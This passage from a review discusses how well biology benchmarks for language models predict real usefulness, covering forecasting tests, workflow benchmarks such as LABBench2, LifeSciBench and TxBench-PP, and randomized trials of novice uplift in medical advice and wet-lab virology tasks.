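The models also misjudged how much a single result should count. Igoe and colleagues revealed the results one at a time and compared how much each model changed its probability with how much the outcomes justified. Every model changed its estimates too much, and the worst, a small open model called Qwen3, changed them by about eight times the justified amount. In the drug data, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad genome-wide summaries than to measurements closer to the hypothesis, although experts had ranked those measurements as more relevant.

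Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 on the episodes, which improved performance a lot, and called them Ibis0. The version with the best Brier score (0.177) ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time. It still changed its estimates too much after individual results, so a model can forecast well overall and still weigh evidence poorly at each step. When the researchers trained this version on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, it stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones, an ability that seems to depend on knowing the particular field.

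### From better forecasts to better experiments

Igoe and colleagues report that Ibis0 is 2.5 times as efficient at choosing experiments as the best leading model. In this test, the model sees a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments, picks one and learns its result. Efficiency is the amount of uncertainty that the result removes, which they measure in bits. A probability of 50% has one bit of uncertainty, and a certainty has none:

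uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose a team thinks a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true. Experiment A would move that estimate to 55% or 45%, depending on the result, and experiment B would move it to 80% or 20%. A would remove less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty and B would remove 0.28, so B is the better choice if they cost the same.

The winning method does this calculation explicitly. For each of the 16 experiments, a program estimates how likely a positive result is. A second model generates a hypothetical positive result and a hypothetical negative one, and Ibis0 outputs its probability after each. The program then picks the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most.

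The first experiment picked in this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average. The best model that simply read the list and picked one removed 0.062 bits, and a random choice removed 0.023. The reported 2.5 is the ratio of the first two figures. For scale, a team that started at 50% would move to about 73% with 0.155 bits, to 65% with 0.062 and to 59% with 0.023.

The improvement comes from the calculation as much as from the model. When Ibis0 read the list and picked without the calculation, it did no better than the other models. It is an open question how well Claude Opus 5 would do with the same calculation. The scoring also favours the winning method. That method picks experiments to change an Ibis0 model's beliefs, and the researchers used an Ibis0 model's beliefs to measure every method's gain.

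A fairer measure is how many experiments each method needs to identify the right answer with confidence. On that measure, the calculation needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than Opus 5. In the data on drugs and gene activity, the best methods tied even when measured in bits. The benefit to a laboratory should therefore be much smaller than 2.5 times. The test also counts all experiments equally, although one might take two days and another three months.

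The study still helps interpret the Gamow LabBench results. Models that pick experiments poorly when asked directly may have enough information to pick better ones if software breaks the choice into smaller questions about what each result would mean.

### Predicting the outcome of a genetic screen

Forecasting is harder when the model gets no related results to work from. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), built at Genentech, tests models this way with 1,920 entries based on published CRISPR screens. In a CRISPR screen, scientists alter thousands of genes, usually one per cell, and see which changes affect an outcome, such as whether leukaemia cells survive a chemotherapy drug. The model reads a description of the screen and predicts which 100 genes are most likely to affect the outcome.

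The score gives more credit for true hits near the top of the list. De Brouwer and colleagues adjust it for guessing, as for a multiple-choice test, so that a random list would score 0 and a perfect list 1. Gemini 3 Pro, the best single model they tested, scored 0.157, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.147. Stronger models have come out since.

The score is very low, but a score of 1 is unrealistic because biology and measurement are noisy. De Brouwer and colleagues found 32 screens that appeared to be repeats of the same experiment and used the top genes from one run to predict the other. These predictions scored nearly twice as high as Gemini's, which makes Gemini's score respectable for a prediction that costs almost nothing.

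However, a much simpler method does almost as well. It ignores the details of the screen and lists the genes that most often mattered in earlier screens of the same broad type. It scored 0.133 and tied with Gemini at 22% on a plain count of hits. Much of its success came from screens of cell growth and survival, where the same essential genes keep turning up. The literature used to train a model covers these genes too, so a large part of the model's score may reflect general knowledge of which genes tend to matter. The models add less when predicting what is special about one experiment, which is the part that would save a laboratory money.

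The models may also score higher by recalling a screen's published results. Gemini did better on screens whose papers had more citations, which suggests that its training data included some of the results. On 19 screens published after September 2025, the language models' scores fell more than those of a small program trained only on older screens. The language models still scored higher than the program, so they are doing more than recalling results. All the models also listed too many genes with known links to disease, probably because scientists write about those genes the most.

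General-purpose models beat the ones built for biology. Biomni, a biomedical agent with specialist tools, scored 0.108, and C2S-Scale, a model trained on single-cell data, scored 0.036. Both ran on older or much smaller language models, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether specialized training helps. But it shows that a model built for biology won't necessarily be good at predicting experiments.

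### Findings newer than the model

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of recall and prediction. Its test, DBench-Bio, uses findings that journals published after the models' release, so the models cannot have memorised them. Each month, a language model turns new abstracts into questions and answers. The first two sets, from December 2025 and January 2026, have about 8,000 questions in 12 fields. A language model grades each tested model's answer from 1 to 5 by how well it matches the published finding.

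Models that reason before answering scored above 90% on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but did poorly on DBench-Bio. One DBench-Bio question was how brusatol, a plant compound, slows stomach cancer. According to the new paper the question was based on, brusatol binds to an enzyme called P4HA2, which sets off a chain of effects that reduces cell division. One model gave five plausible mechanisms, such as blocking a well-known antioxidant pathway, but not the one in the paper. In other cases, models gave textbook facts about a molecule when the question was about a particular experiment.

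These failures are less serious than they sound. Nobody could have worked out the P4HA2 mechanism from earlier knowledge alone, and a cancer biologist might well have made the same five guesses. The model's answer could even be partly true, since a drug can work in several ways and a single new paper may be wrong. Other questions are not about new findings. One covers the main ways cancer cells hide from the immune system, which is textbook material. The low scores show that models cannot predict specific discoveries, but doing so is much harder than helping a scientist choose what to test.

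When Yang and colleagues let GPT-5-Mini search literature published up to the month before the questions, its score barely improved, probably because its training data already covered most of what it found. Putting the model into an agent that plans, searches and reasons in several rounds helped more. GPT-5.2 without any tools still did better than those agents, so the choice of model mattered more than the search.

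Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on MMLU-Pro but did relatively badly on DBench-Bio. Yang and colleagues conclude that knowing many facts does not necessarily lead to discoveries. This is weak evidence, because the models' MMLU-Pro scores were nearly identical and their order may be largely chance. Baichuan-M2 ranked last on both tests. That fits the view that a model needs a certain amount of biological knowledge to make sensible predictions, but that beyond this point knowledge scores are of little use for identifying the best predictor.

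## Benchmarks built from real research tasks

Workflow benchmarks copy larger pieces of research than the tests of experimental judgement, which isolate particular steps such as predicting a result or choosing what to run next. Several workflow benchmarks appeared in 2026, and they differ considerably in which parts of the work they copy and how they score answers.

### Removing the help

One way to make a benchmark more realistic is to remove help that a scientist would not have. LAB-Bench gave models a list of possible answers and, for questions about figures, the figure itself. Its successor, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks in which models must write their own answers and often find the information first. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new tasks than on the matching groups of old ones.

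Part of that drop could come from models no longer being able to gain points by guessing. But guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, and that much only for a model that knows nothing, so the new tasks must be harder in other ways too. The drop alone doesn't mean that LABBench2 predicts usefulness better.

LABBench2 tests how well models read figures and tables in three ways. The model gets an image of the figure or table, gets the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. Scores fell with each version. Models read figures and especially tables well when they had the image, but they struggled to find the right paper and the right place in it. A scientist who already has the paper open could therefore get much better help than the score on the hardest version suggests.

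Some tasks have many correct answers. For example, biologists can copy the same stretch of DNA with many different pairs of primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. LABBench2 marks primer designs with a program that simulates the reaction and accepts any design that works in the simulation. It marks whole cloning plans the same way. In these, the model chooses the DNA pieces, the enzymes and the steps for inserting a gene into a carrier molecule. This method is fairer than comparing each answer with one expert's design, but it only works for procedures that a computer can simulate reliably.

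Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the test still leaves out physical work, unclear goals, and projects that take days or weeks of trial and error.

### Answers that the data settle

Scientists' conclusions can be wrong, as the history of the metformin variant showed, and so can an answer key based on them. For BioMysteryBench, Anthropic asked experts to write questions about facts established independently of the analysis. In one question, Claude received gene activity data from two sets of cells and had to identify which gene the experimenters had disabled in one set. In another, it had to identify the virus that had infected a patient, which a separate laboratory test had already shown. Claude could use any method, and only its final answer counted. Each expert also had to show that the data contained the signal needed to answer the question.

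This design avoids disputes about the answer, but it makes some tasks less natural, since scientists rarely need to work out which gene they disabled. The same skills are useful for real problems, such as spotting swapped samples, and one question does ask which samples came from a person's mother and father. But the test leaves out conclusions that no one can check yet, even though reaching them is a researcher's job.

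*TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026), the LatchBio benchmark on which agents did worst at screening and prioritising hits, applies a similar principle to drug discovery. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent gets files from tests of drug candidates and submits a structured answer, which a program checks. The best combination of model and software, Claude Opus 4.8 in a program called Pi, passed 59.3% of attempts. It passed 72 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 41 every time, so on 31 tasks, whether a laboratory got a passing answer would have depended on which run it used.

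Le and colleagues also read 1,834 failed runs. Among those with an identifiable scientific error, 40% involved the wrong method and 31% a badly chosen cutoff. In one task, models had to pick the kinases (a family of enzymes) that a compound bound strongly. Eight qualified, and a clear gap separated them from the rest, but models kept all 33 that showed any binding.

In another run, a model calculated that the data best supported a link between a vanadium compound and the gene SLC26A2, but then discarded this result in favour of a textbook pair. A knowledge quiz would have rewarded that choice, whereas a benchmark built from real research tasks would have rewarded keeping the result.

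Automatic marking requires every task to have a single defensible answer, so Le and colleagues revised or removed tasks in which reasonable analyses led to incompatible decisions. This makes the marking fair, but it also removes cases in which a scientist would most want a second opinion.

It is also hard to be sure that a problem has only one defensible answer. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems in *GeneBench-Pro*, a test of genomics and quantitative biology published by OpenAI. Based on their findings, the designers changed prompts and data, and redesigned problems where the data did not determine the answer clearly enough.

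### Raw records and longer projects

OpenAI's BioBasicsBench, released in November 2026, has 100 routine tasks that use the kind of raw experimental data scientists see every day. OpenAI used raw data because tests based on published charts and images may miss failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Published figures show experiments that worked, usually in the clearest image available.

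Suppose a scientist runs a gel, which separates proteins by size, to check whether cells make a new protein. A published gel shows one sharp band, but the scientist's gel may show a faint band at the right size, a second one lower down and a smear across half the lanes. A useful assistant has to decide whether the protein has broken down, the gel has failed or the cells need another test. Testing models on raw data like this is closer to real lab work, but somebody still has to decide what an ambiguous image shows, and the model still doesn't handle the sample.

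Benchmarks can also be built from laboratories' own records. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes BenchBench-Protocol, which the laboratory-software company Benchling made from thousands of real experiments to test whether models can troubleshoot and improve laboratory procedures. So many records can cover far more failures than a few experts could invent, but they come from laboratories that use Benchling's software.

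Other benchmarks have longer tasks or tasks more like drug design. In BixBench3, agents must reproduce 20 whole papers, and all 13 models compared scored below 50%. DrugDiscoveryBench has 82 tasks on databases and design, and SMDD-Bench has 502 tasks with hidden solutions.

Long projects are more realistic, but a test can include fewer of them. If each of 20 papers counted as a pass or a fail, a score of 45% would have a margin of error of about 22 points each way. With 750 shorter tasks, the margin would be less than 4 points. The cause of a low score is also harder to identify in a long project, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

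### One task from prompt to grade

Some research questions, such as whether the evidence for a drug is good enough, have no single answer that a program can check. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, marks answers to such questions with rubrics, which are lists of criteria worth different numbers of points. A group of 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years of industry experience, wrote the 750 tasks. The tasks cover seven kinds of work, including handling evidence, designing experiments and judging whether a result in animals is likely to apply to patients.

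One of the tasks is about PILRA, a protein on immune cells. Human genetics suggests that a less active form protects against Alzheimer's disease, so a drug company might want an antibody that blocks PILRA. The antibody doesn't bind to the mouse version, so researchers put human microglia, the brain's immune cells, into mice that lacked a normal immune system and developed Alzheimer's-like plaques. Microglia without PILRA moved towards the plaques more readily, and the brain was less inflamed. The antibody had the same effect on normal human microglia.

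The task is to say whether this is enough proof in a living animal to support the antibody, how strong the evidence is, and what the animal model's main limitations are. The AI model gets one attempt, and a grader then checks its answer against eleven criteria. The last column shows the marks for an invented answer with good reasoning about the mice but no knowledge of what PILRA does outside the brain.

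| What the answer should point out | Points | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| These mice cannot show effects on immune cells elsewhere in the body | 5 | 5 |
| They miss some of the brain inflammation in Alzheimer's | 5 | 5 |
| The experiment favours effects on microglia | 9 | 9 |
| It represents contacts between neurons and microglia poorly | 8 | 8 |
| PILRA restrains inflammation outside the brain | 9 | 0 |
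| PILRA limits the entry and activity of several types of immune cell | 4 | 0 |
| PILRA also affects T cells, by way of other immune cells | 4 | 0 |
| The experiment cannot show which doses would be both safe and effective | 9 | 9 |
| Antibody that binds elsewhere in the body leaves less for the brain | 9 | 0 |
| Blocking PILRA may have opposite effects inside and outside the brain | 5 | 0 |
| The experiment is not sufficient proof | 5 | 5 |
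| Total | 72 | 41 |

The answer scores 41 of 72 points, or 57%. This is below the 70% needed to pass a task in LifeSciBench, although the answer would earn partial credit in the benchmark's average score. It misses five of the eleven criteria, and all five depend on knowing what PILRA does in the rest of the body, so a single gap in knowledge causes the failure.

The final decision is worth only 5 points. An answer that met the ten other criteria but wrongly called the evidence sufficient would score 93% and pass. The task also includes assessing the strength of the evidence, but every criterion concerns a weakness, so an answer earns no points for noting that the genetics, the cells without PILRA and the antibody all agree. With a rubric, graders can credit good reasoning that a multiple-choice question would miss, but the score depends on which reasons the rubric's author thinks matter.

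GPT-Rosalind, the best model at the launch in June 2026, passed 36.1% of tasks and earned an average of 57.6% of the points. On 109 tasks it usually earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. It passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, compared with 28.1% of those with attached files or links. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was 15 points on the text-only tasks but only 6 on the others. Extracting evidence from files therefore limited even the specialist model. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a newer version, so the June scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

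### Can the marks be trusted?

When a benchmark uses a pass mark, small grading errors can change whether an answer passes. Suppose a rubric has 25 criteria of equal weight and an answer meets 18 of them, just enough to pass. A grader that judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time would fail this answer nearly half the time. Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but systematic errors, such as giving too much credit for long answers, don't.

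Liu and colleagues had experts mark some of the answers that the automatic grader also marked, and compared the results. Their paper names the measures of agreement but doesn't give their values. It reports that where a task had no verifiable answer, at least 90% of the experts consulted had to agree on one. This rule supports the answer key but doesn't show whether the grader applied the key correctly.

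The 36.1% is also harder to interpret because the paper gives no human score for comparison. A good neuroscientist might overlook two or three of the points about PILRA and fail as well, so the 70% threshold could be higher or lower than what a competent scientist achieves alone.

BioMysteryBench does include a human comparison, for which Anthropic asked up to five experts to attempt each question. Of the 99 questions, 76 were answered correctly by at least one expert and 23 by none. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.4% of its attempts at the questions an expert solved and 23.5% of its attempts at the rest, where Claude Mythos Preview reached 30%. Anthropic concludes that current models match human experts and sometimes beat them.

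The 23 hard questions are the ones no expert on the panel solved, so any correct answer puts a model ahead of the experts. Another expert might also have solved some of them. The 76 questions that at least one expert solved don't show how well a typical expert does. If five experts tried every question, the average expert could have solved anywhere between 15% and 77% of the full set. Opus 4.6 solved about 65%, so it could be far better than a typical expert or somewhat worse.

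Of the questions that Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% of those in the first group and 44% of those in the second right at least four times out of five. These figures come from an analysis by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged to hold up. A laboratory that ran a hard question only once could not easily tell whether the model would repeat a correct answer or had just been lucky.

### The same model in different software

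An agent's score also depends on the software around the model, often called the harness. *TxBench-PP* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks in Pi, a simple program with three tools, and in their developers' own coding software:

| Model | Pi | Developer's software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.3% | 54.7% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.3% | 47.3% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 46.7% (Codex) |
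| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.3% | 44.0% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 41.3% (Claude Code) |

Every model scored higher in Pi, by an average of 4.4 points for the Claude models (95% interval 1.2 to 7.8) and 5.5 points for the GPT models (1.2 to 9.8). These differences are about as large as Claude's gain in Pi from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scored lower in Codex than its predecessor did in Pi, so someone who compared those two scores might conclude that the newer model was worse.

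Some of the causes have little to do with science. Codex never showed the model the figures in the data files, which put it at a disadvantage on tasks that depended on them. Claude Code runs also broke down more often than Pi runs (1.8% compared with 0.6%), but that explains only about one point of the difference.

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software had a small effect compared with the choice of model. The two findings are compatible. The 11 models' scores in Pi ranged from 18.3% to 59.3%, so a difference of 5 points could easily reverse the order of the top models, but a weak model would still score well below a strong one.

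Tools can also narrow the differences between models. Laurent and colleagues found that access to tools brought models' scores closer together on LABBench2's tasks with DNA sequences, probably mainly because the models could run code. A laboratory that already has good sequence software may therefore gain little from a model that scores higher without tools. In the same tests, one model scored lower because its interface did not accept the required file types, a problem unrelated to its knowledge of biology.

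A published score is therefore incomplete without a description of the set-up. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, lets users run *LABBench2* on a model alone, on a model with tools on the developer's servers, or on an agent in a sealed computing environment. The result would be called a LABBench2 score in all three cases.

### Who writes the tests

Most of the benchmarks' designers have a commercial interest in the results. As the paper discloses, OpenAI developed LifeSciBench and also makes GPT-Rosalind, the top-scoring model. GPT-Rosalind's 10-point lead over GPT-5.5 across 750 tasks is too large to attribute to chance. But OpenAI both decided what good life-science work looks like and trained a model to do it, so the lead may be smaller on tasks that other people have chosen.

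Anthropic likewise wrote BioMysteryBench and tested its own models on it. Reilly and colleagues have the opposite incentive, because their company offers tasks to AI developers. These incentives make results from outsiders more valuable, though they don't show that the scores are wrong.

Benchmark designers have begun to allow such checks. GeneBench-Pro's designers gave 50 unpublished problems to Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, released 10 and kept the rest. LatchBio has published some of its tasks, along with the agents' runs and the programs that grade them. Another check is whether a different organisation's test gives a similar result. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% on CompBioBench, a computational biology test from Genentech and Roche, and 69% on its hardest questions. This makes it less likely that BioMysteryBench merely suited Claude, although the two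 tests use similar kinds of puzzle.

### Realism and prediction

Benchmark designers carefully document how realistic their tasks are. Liu and colleagues surveyed working scientists to decide which tasks to include, then asked 453 independent reviewers to judge them. In 98.3% of their ratings, the reviewers agreed that the tasks reflected real work. Laurent and colleagues used a language model to identify the databases used in 1,000 recent biology papers, then wrote questions about the most common databases and some that experts added.

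The next step would be to compare the scores with something that happens outside the test. There seems to be no published study that does this for any of these benchmarks. Their own papers compare the scores with other things:

| Benchmark | Main evidence of realism | What the designers compared scores with |
|---|---|---|
| LABBench2 | experts' tasks, databases that researchers use | scores on LAB-Bench |
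| LifeSciBench | survey of scientists, 453 reviewers | other models' scores |
| BioMysteryBench | real biological datasets | answers from up to five experts |
| TxBench-PP | real test data, with the context a scientist would have | other models' scores and a few of its own tasks |

The last of these comparisons shows why realism is not enough. Seven of the TxBench-PP tasks closely resemble decisions drug companies make. The agent gets several kinds of results at once and must advance a candidate, hold it or choose between several. In one task, the data on eight compounds clearly favoured one, and most models chose it. In another, no candidate was safe enough to advance, but models picked one anyway because it was active.

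All 11 models in Pi have complete results on six of these decisions. The rank correlation between a model's overall score and its success on the six was only 0.08. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first overall but last on these six, passing 4 of 18 attempts. If this pattern held more widely, a company that used the overall score to choose a model for advancing drug candidates would be choosing almost at random.

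The evidence is too thin to conclude that. With only 11 models, Fisher's formula gives an interval of about −0.55 to 0.65 for the correlation, so the link could be fairly strong in either direction. The 18 attempts also cover only six decisions, so a model that misreads one task every time fails three attempts. And these decisions are still test questions with known answers. The result is a good reason to collect more decisions of this kind. It also suggests that one average can hide how a model performs on the part of the work that matters most to a buyer.

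Testing models on unpublished experimental results can bring a benchmark closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a hypothesis. It cannot have memorised the result from a paper, and its estimate is compared with the experimental result rather than graded against a rubric. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and 21 results are too few to separate models of similar ability. With a larger set, researchers could check whether models that score higher on other benchmarks, such as LifeSciBench, also make better forecasts about unpublished experiments.

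Even good forecasts would not show that a laboratory gets more done. When OpenAI introduced FrontierScience, an earlier test of expert-level scientific reasoning, it wrote that the most important measure is the new discoveries that AI helps to generate, and that its own test "sits upstream of that". Liu and colleagues similarly treat LifeSciBench scores as evidence only of what a model can do on a single task, and suggest that future work compare the scores with studies of models in working laboratories.

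## What people achieve with a model: controlled trials

A scientist who uses a language model still has to describe the problem, judge the reply and do the physical work. Researchers therefore use controlled trials to measure uplift, the user's gain from the model. They randomly assign people to work with models or with only their usual resources, give everyone the same tasks, and compare the results.

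### How a correct answer gets lost

A model that usually gives the right answer can still add little to what beginners achieve with a search engine. In an invented example, beginners whose cells keep dying ask a model for help. They describe the problem fully enough 80% of the time, and given a full description, the model names the right cause 90% of the time. Beginners follow correct advice 75% of the time, and when they do, the remedy works 60% of the time. Beginners save their cells only if all four steps go well, which happens 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.6, or about 32%, of the time. If 30% could have saved their cells with a search engine, the uplift from the model is about 2 percentage points.

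These losses can also change which model is best. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time, but only half of its users follow its long, technical replies. Model B is right 80% of the time, and 70% of its users follow its advice. Model A would score higher on a quiz, but model B's users would act on correct advice 56% of the time, compared with only 45% for model A's users.

### Biology questions at a computer

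Models have helped novices a great deal on tasks that need only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a trial in which 57 people with little or no experience of biology experiments worked on tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Most did one longer task each, either with models or without. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

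Novices' adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so it rose roughly three and a half times, though most answers were still wrong. The paper's headline claim that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) uses an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. A novice who gets 5% of questions right has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to 18% right.

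Novices with models outscored experts on some tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

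But the models often did better without the novices:

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

Novices who could consult several models answered about half as many molecular biology questions correctly as a model working alone. The novices seem to have trusted the models too little. Most (83.1%) tried to check what the models told them, about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A beginner who checks a correct answer without the knowledge to judge it may replace it with a wrong one. Refusals are unlikely to explain the gap, since 89.6% of these participants reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards.

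The novices were even worse at judging their own answers. When they were completely sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without, so an expensive experiment based on such an answer would be wasted more than half the time.

Humanity's Last Exam is the only clear case in which people improved on what the model did alone, but that result is doubtful because a few participants found the questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on that test early for this reason.

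In another exception to the pattern, novices given the longer task of planning a virology project scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, so there was less for a model to find. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions. How much a model helps depends on what information people would have without it, so a scientist who already knows the right paper may gain less than one who doesn't.

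The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a very similar gain on a different writing task. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Neither trial provides much evidence that benchmarks predict usefulness. The first used a benchmark score as its outcome, so it mainly shows that people can pass on part of a model's knowledge. Its results on the written questions also come from only ten people. Some participants in the study had practice testing language models, and the ten may have included some of them.

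### Chatbots and medical advice

A large medical trial gives a closer look at where correct answers get lost between model and user, because it recorded their conversations. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about everyday medical problems. Participants had to say which conditions might be involved and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the correct answers beforehand. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever it normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

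| Stage | A relevant condition appears |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario and answers alone | 94.9% |
| The model mentions it while talking to a user | about 69% |
| The user names it in the final answer | less than 34.5% |

The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people using models did. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

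Part of the first drop in the table happened because people did not know what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

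The second drop came from users choosing badly among the model's suggestions. A model typically suggested about two conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The true gap between models and users may be somewhat smaller than the measured one. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25, and worried patients might write more carefully. All three models date from 2024.

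The trial includes a direct test of whether exam scores predict what users achieve, which is rare. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios from MedQA, the test of medical knowledge. They compared the model's exam score with its users' results for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

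This is good evidence that a high exam score does not guarantee good results for users, but weaker evidence about how well exam scores rank models. With only three models, nearly all of the variation is between medical topics, so the comparison mostly tests whether a model's users do best on the topics where the model scores highest. Some exam scores were also very noisy. For example, only six questions dealt with tinnitus, which gives that score a margin of error of about 30 points each way. Noise that large would hide all but a strong link between exam scores and users' results.

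Simulated patients were not a good substitute for people either. In a second experiment, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their performance on a scenario was unrelated to people's performance on it. They also behaved too uniformly, choosing the right kind of care either all ten times or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. A developer who tests a research assistant on simulated scientists could be misled in the same way.

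### Beginners at the bench

Laboratory trials also test whether people can carry out a model's advice by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it completed the task on the first attempt.

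If the model had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot does not show what either group could have done alone. The pilot's observations of how people worked are more informative. An earlier version of the study used a model that accepted speech and video, but most people preferred text. That model's instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not seem to make that mistake, but some participants said its replies were so detailed that reading them slowed their work.

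A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff set goals but gave no instructions on how to reach them. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to both models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the goal.

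The organisers picked models that did well on laboratory-protocol questions, the Virology Capabilities Test and DNA-cloning problems, and the safety filters that might have blocked answers were off. If high scores on such tests reliably predicted large gains for beginners, the beginners in this trial should have gained a lot.

Three core tasks represented the main steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless one. Only 5.2% of the people with models completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those without. The results for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial:

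| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The most convincing sign that models helped is in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% compared with 62.5%). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. However, this was the best result of several comparisons, so it is more likely to be due to chance than a result from a single planned comparison.

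Four people with a model and five people without completed all three core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

To get a sharper estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related but not identical, and it allows for some participants being better at everything. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. A modest benefit is the best guess, and a very large one is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the tasks, which is a reason to trust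 it less than the planned analysis.

They also split the four main tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, the group with models had a higher completion rate than the group without. But the steps within a task follow one another, so if more people with models start a task, more of them will usually reach its second and third steps. The 21 steps therefore provide far fewer than 21 separate pieces of evidence.

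### Too few people and too few models

The trial was too small for its main question. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would raise the success rate to about 12%, which would matter a lot to anyone worried about misuse. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly 300 people in each group. The finding of no significant difference therefore makes an enormous effect improbable, but it leaves open whether models had a smaller effect or none.

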